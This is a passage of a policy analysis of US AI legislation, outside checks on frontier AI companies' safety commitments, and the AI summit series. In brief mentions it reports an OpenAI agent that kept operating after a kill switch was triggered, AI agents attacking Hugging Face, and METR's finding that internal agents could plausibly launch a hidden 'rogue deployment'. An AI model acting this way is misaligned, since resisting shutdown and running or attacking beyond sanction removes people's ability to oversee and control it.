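The AI Kill Switch Act, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would also require companies to keep the technical ability to shut their systems down. This is not trivial, since Tom's Hardware reports that one of OpenAI's agents kept going after staff activated a kill switch. Fines would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. At the higher rate, a company would owe $600 million after 30 days, the same as the European maximum in the earlier example.

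The bill has gaps. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers only incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing" and systems that a company offers to others. Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, but that breach began during a test and involved an unreleased model. The revenue test might also miss a model in its first year on sale, if the bill counts each model's revenue separately.

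Anthropic's draft is the most restrained of the three. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Registered outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. No other federal agency could suspend a model. The bill would also override some state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting.

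The argument for letting an official decide is that it would be faster. The agents' attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, and a government that needed weeks to build a case would have acted long after it ended. The argument for requiring a judge is that an official could use an emergency power against a company for political reasons. Anthropic has a direct interest in this question because the Commerce Department took its Mythos and Fable models off the market in June without asking a court first. The concern is still legitimate, and judges can issue temporary orders within a day or so when the evidence is strong. Proof would be a greater obstacle than speed, because the government would have to convince a judge that a disaster was near while the developer, which knows far more about the model, argued that it was not.

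A sensible compromise would let an official halt a model for a few days but require a judge's approval for a longer halt. None of the three proposals, as their sponsors and lawyers have described them, works this way.

### After the November elections

The midterm elections gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January 2027. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, put their majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. A national standard that simply replaces state law now looks unlikely to pass. Lieu, who will be the fourth-ranking House Democrat, has said he would reject a bill that stops states from setting stricter rules than the federal ones. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, will also join the House.

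Democrats still cannot legislate alone, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and at least four Republicans would have to agree. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted. Trump has promised never to "stifle" AI, and his administration wants a national standard that is "minimally burdensome".

Trahan's revision would also expand incident reporting and add audits for AI systems that help build their successors. Republican support for it is uncertain. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not accepted her changes. Without his support, the bill could pass the House and then stall, but winning him over might require giving up the floor that many Democrats want.

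Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a much stricter proposal, which would pause advanced AI development until a new federal safety agency exists, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Safety rules have some support in both parties. A new House caucus on AI safety has more than two dozen members, and its three leaders include a Republican. Lieu hopes to pass the AI Kill Switch Act before the current Congress ends on 3 January, but the bill was still in committee in late November.

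The states may move faster, because Democrats took full control of six more state governments and won attorney general offices in five states, including Texas and Ohio. Developers planning for 2027 should therefore assume that the state laws will apply as written and that more states may copy them.

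## Judging from outside whether commitments were kept

Courts and regulators have ruled on almost none of frontier developers' promises, so researchers, journalists, campaigners and members of parliament have done most of the judging. These outsiders can't demand a company's logs, so they rely on what it publishes, what it tells them when they ask, and what its partners or staff reveal.

### From a promise to a verdict

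A careful check has four steps:

1. Copy out the exact wording of the promise, including its deadline and the models it covers.
2. Write down what evidence would show that the company kept the promise, and what would show that it broke it.
3. Look for that evidence in the company's documents, then ask the company and anyone else who would know, such as a government evaluator.
4. Separate "the company did not do it" from "the company did not say whether it did it".

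The second step should come before the third, because someone who starts with the company's documents may accept whatever they contain as enough.

A numerical threshold makes the first two steps easier, but there can still be disagreement about whether it applies. According to *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, published in the newsletter Model Republic, xAI wrote in its framework that it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, it released a coding model that scored 71.9%. xAI argued that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. If the framework's wording covers every model xAI deploys, the company broke its promise. An exemption that a company announces after a bad result deserves little weight unless the original text supports it.

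The meaning of silence depends on the promise. If Larkfield promised to publish a framework and nobody can find one, it has broken its word. If it promised to protect its model weights and has published nothing about how, an outsider has learned much less. Suppose that half of the companies that promise weight security deliver it, that a fifth of those describe their measures in public, and that companies that did nothing publish nothing. Out of 100 companies, 40 kept the promise silently and 50 broke it silently:

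chance that a silent company kept its promise = 40 ÷ (40 + 50) ≈ 44%

Silence lowers the estimate only from 50% to 44%. If four-fifths of the careful companies described their measures, silence would lower it to 17%. Silence is therefore stronger evidence on subjects that careful companies usually discuss, such as test results, than on security.

### Which Seoul signatories have published a framework

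The easiest Seoul promise to check is the one to publish a framework for severe risks before the Paris summit of February 2025. As of December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* accounted for all 20 signatories.

| | Signed in May 2024 | Joined later |
|---|---|---|
| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| Published another kind of document | IBM, Samsung | None |
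| Published neither | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 01.AI, MiniMax |

Zhang and colleagues report that eight of the twenty signatories had not published a framework, including all three Chinese signatories. The Chinese companies are Zhipu, 01.AI and MiniMax, and the other five are IBM, Samsung, Inflection, Mistral and the Technology Innovation Institute. Twelve out of twenty is the better figure for how many did publish one, because the companies promised a framework for severe risks. A more generous count would be fourteen, adding IBM, which summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung, which published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices.

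METR still counted twelve companies in June 2026. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, also found no framework from Mistral or Zhipu (now Z.ai). The latest available count is therefore 60% of signatories, well over a year after the deadline.

Even this simple count is easy to misread. Bengio and colleagues also give the number twelve, but they count companies that published or updated a framework during 2025. Sources also disagree about Z.ai. The Future of Life Institute's November 2025 sheet recorded its framework as published, contrary to METR's list from about the same time and the institute's own later edition. Nor does the count show how many signatories met the February deadline. METR still listed Nvidia among the companies without a framework in March 2025, so at most eleven signatories were on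 time, one of them with a draft.

Whether a company kept a commitment depends on how the commitment is worded. Mistral, for example, signed the EU Code and may have given the AI Office a framework that the public has never seen, but that would not satisfy a promise to publish one. DeepSeek and Alibaba have no published framework either, but they did not break the Seoul commitments because they never signed them.

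### What companies did about their White House promises

The 2023 promises are harder to check because most concern conduct. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies that had signed by July 2024, when Apple joined. The team divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company uses outside red-teamers or has a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers scored each company on each indicator, and the whole team settled disagreements. They used only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024.

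The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 indicators (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%) and Google (77%), while Apple came last with four (13%). The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the first group's business better.

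Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven of them scored zero. The paper gives two averages for this commitment, 17% in its summary and 22.9% in its results. Only the lower figure fits its other numbers. Three companies met two of the three indicators, two met one, and the rest met none:

(3 × 2 + 2 × 1) ÷ (16 × 3) = 8 ÷ 48 ≈ 17%

A zero here means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company protected its weights. The company may still have protected them, and only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting. Some companies on the list barely develop models, so they had few weights to protect. But Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each described some of their security without obvious harm, which weakens the excuse that any disclosure would help thieves.

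High scores can also mislead. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated sound and images, partly because half of them made no models that produce either and received the points automatically. Meta received a point for protecting children because it works with two child protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct worked against them, because the commitment did not specify what protecting children required.

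The two researchers initially disagreed on 117 of the 480 scores, almost one in four. Each indicator is worth 3.3 percentage points, so OpenAI's lead over Anthropic is only one indicator and means very little. The gap between OpenAI and Apple is far too large to explain in the same way.

The study also can't show how much the promises changed what developers did. Developers might have red-teamed their models anyway, since embarrassing model behavior is bad for business. To measure the effect, someone would have had to record each company's practices before it signed.

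### How much the published frameworks promise

A company that has published a framework has kept one of its Seoul commitments, but the framework may contain little that anyone can hold the company to. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assesses all twelve frameworks for SaferAI, a risk-management nonprofit. It scores each one against 65 weighted criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gives a quotation and reasons for each score.

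Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that matched the best framework on every criterion.

| Part of the framework | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
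| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The 54% ceiling is useful for answering the objection that the criteria are impossible to meet, because at least one developer has already written each of the practices behind it into its framework. The gap is widest for governance, where companies can borrow practices from older industries. For example, only Anthropic described in detail a role like an executive risk officer, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

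The scores cover what the frameworks contain, not what the companies did, and the companies never promised at Seoul to match nuclear power stations. Anthropic's 34% therefore does not mean that it kept a third of its promises. Some of the gaps do concern promises made at Seoul, though. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. Such wording falls short of the companies' Seoul promise of checkable thresholds.

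Most of the frameworks also use phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions, including whether to pause. An outsider can't identify anything that would count as breaking such a promise. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks work better as internal tools than as a way to hold companies to account. Several companies have since rewritten their frameworks, and SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, so the 2025 scores are partly out of date.

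### The 2026 index

The Future of Life Institute's index is broader. A panel of seven academics and policy specialists graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence up to 3 June 2026. The reviewers decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades on a scale where A+ is 4.3 and F is 0.

| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Answered the institute's survey |
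|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | D | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | F | No |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | No |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | No |

"Existential safety" covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Grades there are low because the panel thinks nobody has a convincing plan.

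The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. Answering may have raised their grades, because the survey is itself one of the indicators and the answers gave reviewers evidence that they lacked for the other companies. But careful companies may also be more willing to answer. For the first time, xAI did not reply, and it fell from fourth place to seventh. In the 2025 sheet, the institute had recorded xAI's framework as "substantially implemented" on the company's own word. In 2026, having no reply, it recorded implementation as in progress, again without an outside check of what xAI did.

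Asking a company can still reveal what its public documents leave out. In its reply, OpenAI reported no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents. Nobody could have established that just from the absence of a published document. OpenAI still had reporting duties under SB 53, whatever its own policy was.

The index also covers actions that no company promised to take. One indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 open letter, organised by the institute, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence. A company may have good reasons not to sign, and its refusal is not evidence of whether it kept the commitments it made at Seoul.

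Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all reportedly weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause, as Anthropic did in Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted this as the voluntary system eroding before governments had put a durable alternative in place. These changes also make compliance harder to measure, because weaker promises are easier to keep. Observers should therefore record each version of a promise and judge conduct against the one in force at the time.

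### Google and the late model card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, calling it experimental, and within days opened it to users of its free Gemini app. It did not publish a model card, which summarizes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests, until 16 April, 22 days after the release. A fuller version followed on 28 April. Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, had said in early April that Google had already tested the model for safety and would publish the card when the model left its experimental stage.

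In late August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, in an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI. They asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name the governments and outside testers involved, with dates. Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made at Seoul, and that its models undergo rigorous checks by AISI and others. It also told Time magazine that AISI had received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the model's release.

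The four-step check gives a different answer for each promise:

| Promise | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul: assess risks before deployment | Google said it had tested the model first, and published results later | Probably kept, but mostly on Google's word |
| Seoul: consider outside and government test results "as appropriate" | AISI received the model after release | No clear breach, because Google decides what is appropriate |
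| Seoul: publish how the company carries out its commitments | Google DeepMind's framework was public, but the card was 22 days late for users | No clear breach, because the text sets no deadline for each model |
| White House, 2023: report publicly on significant new models, including safety evaluations | No report for the first 22 days | Broken if the report was due at release, which the text does not specify |

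The parliamentarians had a good complaint about Google's conduct, but they based it on the Seoul commitments, which don't mention model cards. Google's promise to the White House to publish reports on its most capable new models would have supported the complaint better. Google's defence that the model was experimental is also weak. That might justify a delay while a few hundred testers try a model, but the reasons for publishing safety results apply in full once anyone can use it.

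Google's reply is less reassuring than it sounds because AISI got access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after its release. Testing at that point can find problems, but it could not have informed the decision to release. For three weeks, the public could not check whether the model was dangerous or whether Google had skipped its own tests, though the evidence does not show that either was true. If a large frontier developer did the same today with a model that SB 53 covers, it would break the law by publishing its transparency report late, whatever it called the release.

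### What a score can and cannot show

Scores depend on the choice of criteria, sometimes to the point of reversing a ranking. The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Governance* (2025) sets out scores on SaferAI's criteria for how five companies make decisions about risk. Four criteria count equally:

| Criterion | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|
| Named owners for each key risk | 25% | 75% |
| Management risk committee | 0% | 0% |
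| Rules for deciding whether to proceed | 75% | 10% |
| Procedures for escalating incidents | 75% | 75% |
| Average | 44% | 40% |

Without the criterion on deciding whether to proceed, Anthropic would fall to 33% and xAI would rise to 50%. Few people would want to remove it, since that decision is the purpose of a framework. But giving it twice the weight of the others would put Anthropic much further ahead, at 50% to 34%. A reader who cares about a particular risk will learn more from the individual criteria than from the total.

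Most scores also reward disclosure, partly by design, because several of the commitments are promises to be open. A company can therefore raise its score by publishing a better document without changing how it treats its models, and a company that does good work without publicizing it will look negligent. SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, said in 2025 that Google had scored comparatively low despite doing some good safety research, because its policies contained few firm commitments. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has to assume official reports are truthful and that it can't assess how much companies spend on protecting their model weights.

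None of these scores measures whether a model is safe. According to eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), the grades don't certify how safely individual models perform in use. DeepSeek received an F partly because it has not published a framework. The grade doesn't estimate the chance that its models will cause a catastrophe, which also depends on how capable they are.

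Researchers with access to a company's internal systems can find things that scoring public documents would not reveal. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information about how the companies used them. METR concluded that AI agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without any human knowing. But the companies had to agree to give access, and outsiders can't repeat the study as they can Wang and colleagues' scoring, which uses public evidence.

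Developers could, with little effort, make it much easier for outsiders to judge whether they kept their commitments. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies report what they have done about each commitment six months after making it, and that governments specify from the start what evidence would be enough to show that a commitment was kept. For the White House accord, such a report would be due on 29 March 2027, but the signatories have not promised one.

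## How summits and conferences make and extend commitments

Much of the wording that outsiders now have to judge comes from international summits. Governments have held four AI summits since 2023, at Bletchley Park in England, in Seoul, in Paris and in New Delhi. The Seoul commitments are still the only ones from these summits under which companies publish safety frameworks.

### From a draft to a deadline

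A summit commitment usually begins as a draft by the host government, which borrows from existing texts. For Seoul, the British and Korean hosts could draw on three published company frameworks. The UK government lists the Bletchley agreements, the White House commitments and the G7 code among the texts the Seoul commitments built on.

Companies and governments then bargain over the wording. Hosts rarely publish drafts, so outsiders have to guess who wanted what. The phrase "as appropriate", which appears four times in the eight Seoul commitments, may have helped persuade reluctant companies to sign, but the final text doesn't show who asked for it.

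The host then announces the signatories. It wants a long list, and a vaguer text is easier to sign. Perrigo (2026) reports in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* that India's technology minister expected at least 70 signatories at New Delhi. Nolan (2026) reports in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* that the declaration was widely expected on a Friday but came out late on Saturday, with 88 countries and international organisations backing it.

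Finally, a later meeting serves as the deadline for commitments made at an earlier one. The Seoul signatories had about nine months to publish their frameworks before the Paris summit. In September 2024, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted only four companies with a framework. By the deadline at most eleven had one, so up to seven companies published theirs in about five months. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that more than half of at least 12 frameworks dated from that year. The summit deadline probably led several companies to publish sooner, although some were also preparing for the EU's AI Act.

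| Summit | Governments that signed | Notable absences | What companies promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | None among the leading AI powers | To let governments help test models |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders' declaration: 10 countries and the EU. Ministers' statement: 27 countries and the EU | China | The Seoul commitments |
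| Paris, February 2025 | About 58 countries, including China | The US and the UK | Nothing comparable to the Seoul commitments |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 88 or 89 countries, depending on the count, including the US and China | None among the leading AI powers | To publish data on how people use AI, and to test models in more languages |

### Bletchley: getting China to sign

A House of Lords committee suggested in 2018 that Britain host an AI summit in London by the end of 2019. The idea became practical in May 2023, when the heads of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI met Rishi Sunak, then prime minister. According to Ritchie and colleagues, they argued that Britain could lead an international meeting on AI governance. Sunak announced the summit the next month, so the companies helped create the series of summits at which they were later asked to make commitments.

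The hardest decision was whether to invite China. Some members of Sunak's party objected, while his advisers thought an agreement without China would mean far less. Nobody knew whether China would accept, but it sent a delegation and endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, which named the risks from frontier models but put no duties on developers. Ritchie and colleagues call the declaration the first joint commitment to address global AI risk signed by all the leading AI nations.

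Britain had also asked frontier companies to publish their safety policies before the summit, according to the UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*. This was an early version of the method used at Seoul, but the request came from a single government, which wanted to see how companies were putting their existing voluntary commitments into practice. Several companies had made joint commitments at the White House that July, but those did not include publishing a safety framework with thresholds.

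Participants agreed to hold more summits and to produce a regular scientific report on the risks, now called the *International AI Safety Report*. An interim edition was ready for Seoul, and full editions came out shortly before Paris and New Delhi. Producing the report is one of the few tasks the series has completed each time. It had a named chair, Yoshua Bengio, and a clear product to deliver.

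### Seoul: one text for companies and three for governments

The Seoul summit produced four texts in two days. On 21 May 2024, sixteen companies made the Seoul commitments. The same day, the leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed to a general declaration and a separate statement on safety science. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement.

The leaders did not endorse the companies' promises or offer to check whether the companies kept them. In the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), which reproduces the three government texts, they "note" the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a word diplomats use to acknowledge a document without endorsing it. In the next paragraph, by contrast, they "welcome" their own statement on safety science.

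The ministers went a little further, recognising that governments have a role in setting up national frameworks to manage the risks of frontier models, and a growing role in promoting credible outside evaluation. Legislators who want a binding law could cite this passage, though it doesn't oblige any country to pass one.

China attended in person and joined the ministers' discussions, but the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* does not list it as a signatory. One Chinese developer, Zhipu, did sign the company text. It could do so because companies and governments signed separate texts, which is an advantage of summits that deal with companies directly. But no government had agreed to make sure that Zhipu followed through.

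The leaders' statement on safety science, which set out their shared ambition to build an international network of public institutes, led to action fairly quickly. According to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network*, US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo launched the network at Seoul. Its members first met six months later and have since run joint tests. Several of the institutes already had staff and budgets, and the US had offered to host the first meeting.

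### The San Francisco conference

Of the sixteen companies that promised at Seoul to write safety frameworks, thirteen had none when they signed. To help them, the UK's AISI and the research centre GovAI held a conference in the San Francisco Bay Area on 21 and 22 November 2024, immediately after the network's first meeting.

It was a closed event for about 100 people. The companies that had signed at Seoul came first on the guest list. The organisers chose the others for their record of relevant work, particularly hands-on technical work, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request. The *Response* lists more than 40 organisations, including METR, RAND, the EU AI Office and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The nuclear regulator was a sensible choice, since it has decades of experience deciding how much risk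 is acceptable.

The AI Security Institute's *Conference on frontier AI safety frameworks* sets out the call for papers, which followed the Seoul commitments almost item by item. Companies could present a draft framework and hear criticism before publishing it. Researchers could write on how test results should feed into a risk assessment, how to secure model weights or what outsiders should be allowed to see. The organisers also asked, "Who should set thresholds and why?"

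GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) reports 51 accepted papers, debate, several areas of consensus and directions for future work, but does not list the areas of consensus. The organisers had planned to publish most of the submissions with light edits.

The conference was useful because writing a framework is partly a technical problem. Suppose Larkfield had signed at Seoul and brought a draft of its biology threshold to San Francisco. An evaluator might have pointed out that the trial was too small, and Larkfield could have recruited more graduates before publishing. Ministers at a summit have a day to agree on a text, which leaves no time for that kind of discussion.

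### How far the technical work travelled

It is harder to say how much of this work reached later documents, though some links are on record. GovAI, which co-hosted the conference, reports that it gave several companies feedback on their frameworks. One of its directors, Markus Anderljung, became a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU Code, in the part on systemic risk. The EU AI Office was also on the British government's list.

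These links show that ideas could have moved from the conference into the Code, but not that any particular clause did. The first draft of the Code came out a week before the conference, so some of the resemblance must have another source. Both groups were also reading the same company frameworks. Demonstrating influence would require finding a proposal that was missing from the first draft, appeared in a conference paper and turned up in a later draft.

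The conference's influence is also hard to trace in two guides to writing frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, published its *Issue Brief* two weeks before the conference. It drew the brief's list of framework components from the Seoul commitments, its members' published frameworks and expert advice. The summit's influence on this industry guidance is therefore documented, but the conference could have influenced it only through early drafts and conversations.

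The second guide is *Emerging practices in frontier AI safety frameworks*, by Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson, which AISI published in early 2025. It summarises what companies, governments and researchers then thought about identifying risks, reducing them and governing the process. Given its subject and timing, it probably came out of the San Francisco discussions, but this is unconfirmed because its abstract mentions only the Seoul commitments.

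Later meetings took up parts of this work, though they were not formal successors. In October 2025, *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025) followed up an expert meeting by comparing company frameworks with international risk management standards. The comparison could matter in practice because California requires developers to describe how they incorporate such standards. In March 2026, more than 200 policymakers, researchers and technologists met in Washington. The organisers' account, *Technical Innovations for AI Policy 2026*, reports a common worry that evaluations, standards and safety frameworks are not keeping pace with AI.

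### The shared thresholds that never came

The ministers at Seoul also planned for governments to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify the thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and to define the capabilities that could pose such risks. They aimed to have proposals ready "for consideration" before the Paris summit.

The ministers had already agreed that severe risks could come from a model that meaningfully helps non-state groups develop or use chemical or biological weapons, or from one that can evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. To turn the first of these into a threshold, they would have had to decide how much help is "meaningful" and how to measure it. If they had chosen a doubling of novices' success rate in a standard trial, Larkfield could no longer have set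 its own threshold at a fivefold increase.

The ministers promised only to work towards proposals that others would then consider, but the publicity made the plan sound firmer. The British announcement said countries had agreed for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds. The headline of Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* described them as setting "red lines", though the article noted that the statement lacked specificity.

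GovAI's Jonas Schuett then led a survey on thresholds for advanced AI with the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, as groundwork. But in its call for papers that autumn, AISI was still asking who should set thresholds. Neither the Paris summit in February 2025 nor the later one in New Delhi produced agreed thresholds.

The Frontier Model Forum, a group of AI companies, published a report on risk categories and thresholds in June 2025, but each developer continued to choose its own. A common standard was meant to prevent the resulting variation. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, frameworks differ in their tiers and thresholds, how often developers test, and the safety margin between a test result and a threshold. They also differ on whether a developer might delete a model's weights or only pause its work.

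#### Why the plan failed

The wording made failure easy because the ministers did not name a country to lead the work, a body to write the proposals or a method for choosing between them. No particular government would be to blame if no proposals arrived before Paris. By contrast, the scientific report and the network of institutes, which also came out of the summits, both had someone in charge.

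The politics also changed within months. Sunak lost the British election in July 2024, and Donald Trump won the American one in November. France, as the next host, gave more attention to investment and public benefit. *International AI Safety Summits*, an online overview of the series, counts 58 countries that signed the Paris statement on inclusive AI. The US and the UK did not sign it. Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris that excessive regulation could kill a promising industry. The British government, by contrast, wanted more clarity on global governance and more attention to national security, so a text that satisfied it would probably have been even less acceptable to the US.

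The immaturity of the science is a weaker explanation for the lack of a proposal. The ministers acknowledged that they needed more data on some risks, but about eleven companies published frameworks by the same deadline, with the same evidence, and most of those frameworks contained thresholds of some kind. Governments could have responded to the uncertainty by proposing a cautious, provisional threshold and planning to revise it.

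A deeper obstacle is that most of the 27 countries have no frontier developers. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Perrigo that frontier development is so concentrated in the US, with a little in China, that nothing forces a global conversation. A threshold would mainly have bound American companies, and China had not signed the statement. Once the US lost interest, the other signatories could still agree on a threshold, but they could do little with it unless they had a market as large as the EU's.

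### What New Delhi added and left out

India hosted the fourth summit in February 2026, the first in the Global South. The government organised it around three themes, "People, Planet, and Progress". The introduction to *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh), a Carnegie India collection, traces how the focus of the summits moved from the existential risks of frontier systems to the effects of AI on people's lives.

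The New Delhi Declaration is non-binding and covers subjects such as access to AI, skills, science and energy efficiency. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026) counts 89 countries and the EU as supporters, slightly more than Nolan does. Both the US and China endorsed the declaration. The agreement is wider than Bletchley's, but it was easier to reach because it places so few demands on the countries where frontier developers work.

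Companies made their own promises on 19 February, under the title New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. There are two:

1. **Real-world use.** Companies will analyse how people use their AI systems and publish the findings in anonymised, aggregated form, so that governments and researchers can study the effects on jobs, skills, productivity and the economy.
2. **Languages and cultures.** Companies will strengthen the testing of their systems in under-represented languages and cultural settings, especially in the global South.

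The Indian government announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments as a voluntary framework that leading frontier companies had adopted together with Indian ones. Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'* names Sarvam and Soket among the Indian developers. Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw called the framework a "shared commitment for inclusive and shared AI", according to LatestLY.

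Neither promise includes a risk threshold, a safety framework or a condition for stopping. The first would be more useful to economists than to people worried about biological weapons. The second could still improve safety, since safeguards can be weaker in languages other than English. Larkfield could keep both promises by publishing a table of how customers use its model and adding tests in Hindi and Swahili, even while releasing a model that failed the company's own biology threshold.

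The larger loss was follow-up on earlier commitments. Perrigo notes that the New Delhi commitments made no overt mention of earlier summits' attempts to coordinate action on risk. A year after the Seoul deadline, several signatories still had no published framework, and New Delhi would have been an obvious place to ask them why. The British and Korean governments secured the Seoul commitments, but follow-up depended on whether the next hosts, France and then India, wanted to pursue it.

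Opinions of the result varied. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Nolan that it was good to have any commitments at all and hoped they would begin a process leading to binding agreements. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute said that people had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control urgently in the corridors, but that none of this appeared in the official outcome. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an AI auditing company, liked the emphasis on welfare and happiness and doubted that a Western summit would have chosen it. These views are compatible, because a summit can usefully broaden the discussion and still neglect commitments made at earlier summits.

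The American position limits what any later summit can do. "We totally reject global governance of AI," the White House official Michael Kratsios said in New Delhi. Switzerland is due to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027. Without a new agreement, the Swiss could still restore some of the lost pressure by asking every Seoul signatory for a link to its framework and publishing the answers.

### The United Nations and the US–China dialogue

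Two UN processes now overlap with the summits. Both came out of the Global Digital Compact, which the leaders at Seoul had looked forward to and which governments adopted in September 2024. The General Assembly settled their terms in August 2025. One is an independent scientific panel of 40 experts that summarises the evidence on AI. The other is a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the Assembly planned to hold in Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

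The UN's main advantage is that every country has a seat and no host government decides who is invited. Governments that distrust a British-led scientific report may also be more willing to accept one from the UN's panel. But the panel's reports are not meant to prescribe policy, and its mandate excludes military uses. The dialogue is a forum for governments and others to exchange views. Neither can require a developer to do anything, and neither has collected signatures from companies as the hosts did at Seoul. The panel also covers much of the same ground as the *International AI Safety Report*, so the panel and the report could duplicate each other's work unless they divide the subject.

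US-China talks have far fewer participants and potentially more power. Axios reported that after President Trump met President Xi in September 2026, the US announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The Chinese government's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November.

Nolan puts the combined US and Chinese share of global AI computing infrastructure at roughly 90%. An agreement between the two countries could therefore cover most frontier development without the consent of 80 other governments. Each also has some means of making its companies comply. China already requires security assessments for public AI services, and the US showed in June that it could use export controls to take Anthropic's models off the market.

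So far, the United States and China have agreed to talk but not to hold developers to a standard. Even their incident channel depends on domestic reporting rules that mostly don't exist. Suppose one of Larkfield's models broke into a Chinese hospital's computers. The US government could warn Beijing only if it knew about the break-in, and if nobody was injured, neither the state laws nor any federal rule would clearly require Larkfield to report it to Washington. For the channel to work, both countries will need domestic reporting duties broad enough to cover such incidents.

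Other countries have reason to be uneasy about a deal between the United States and China. It might reduce the risk of catastrophe but still leave them with no say in what counts as acceptable. Bengio told Nolan that he did not want a world in which two dominant powers each control a part.

### Whether summits lead to law

Supporters of the summits expected voluntary promises to prepare the way for binding ones. In the British announcement of the Seoul commitments, Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said they would help lay the foundation for domestic regulation. Ben Garfinkel of GovAI expected the commitments to speed up work on shared standards and help the public judge whether companies were doing enough.

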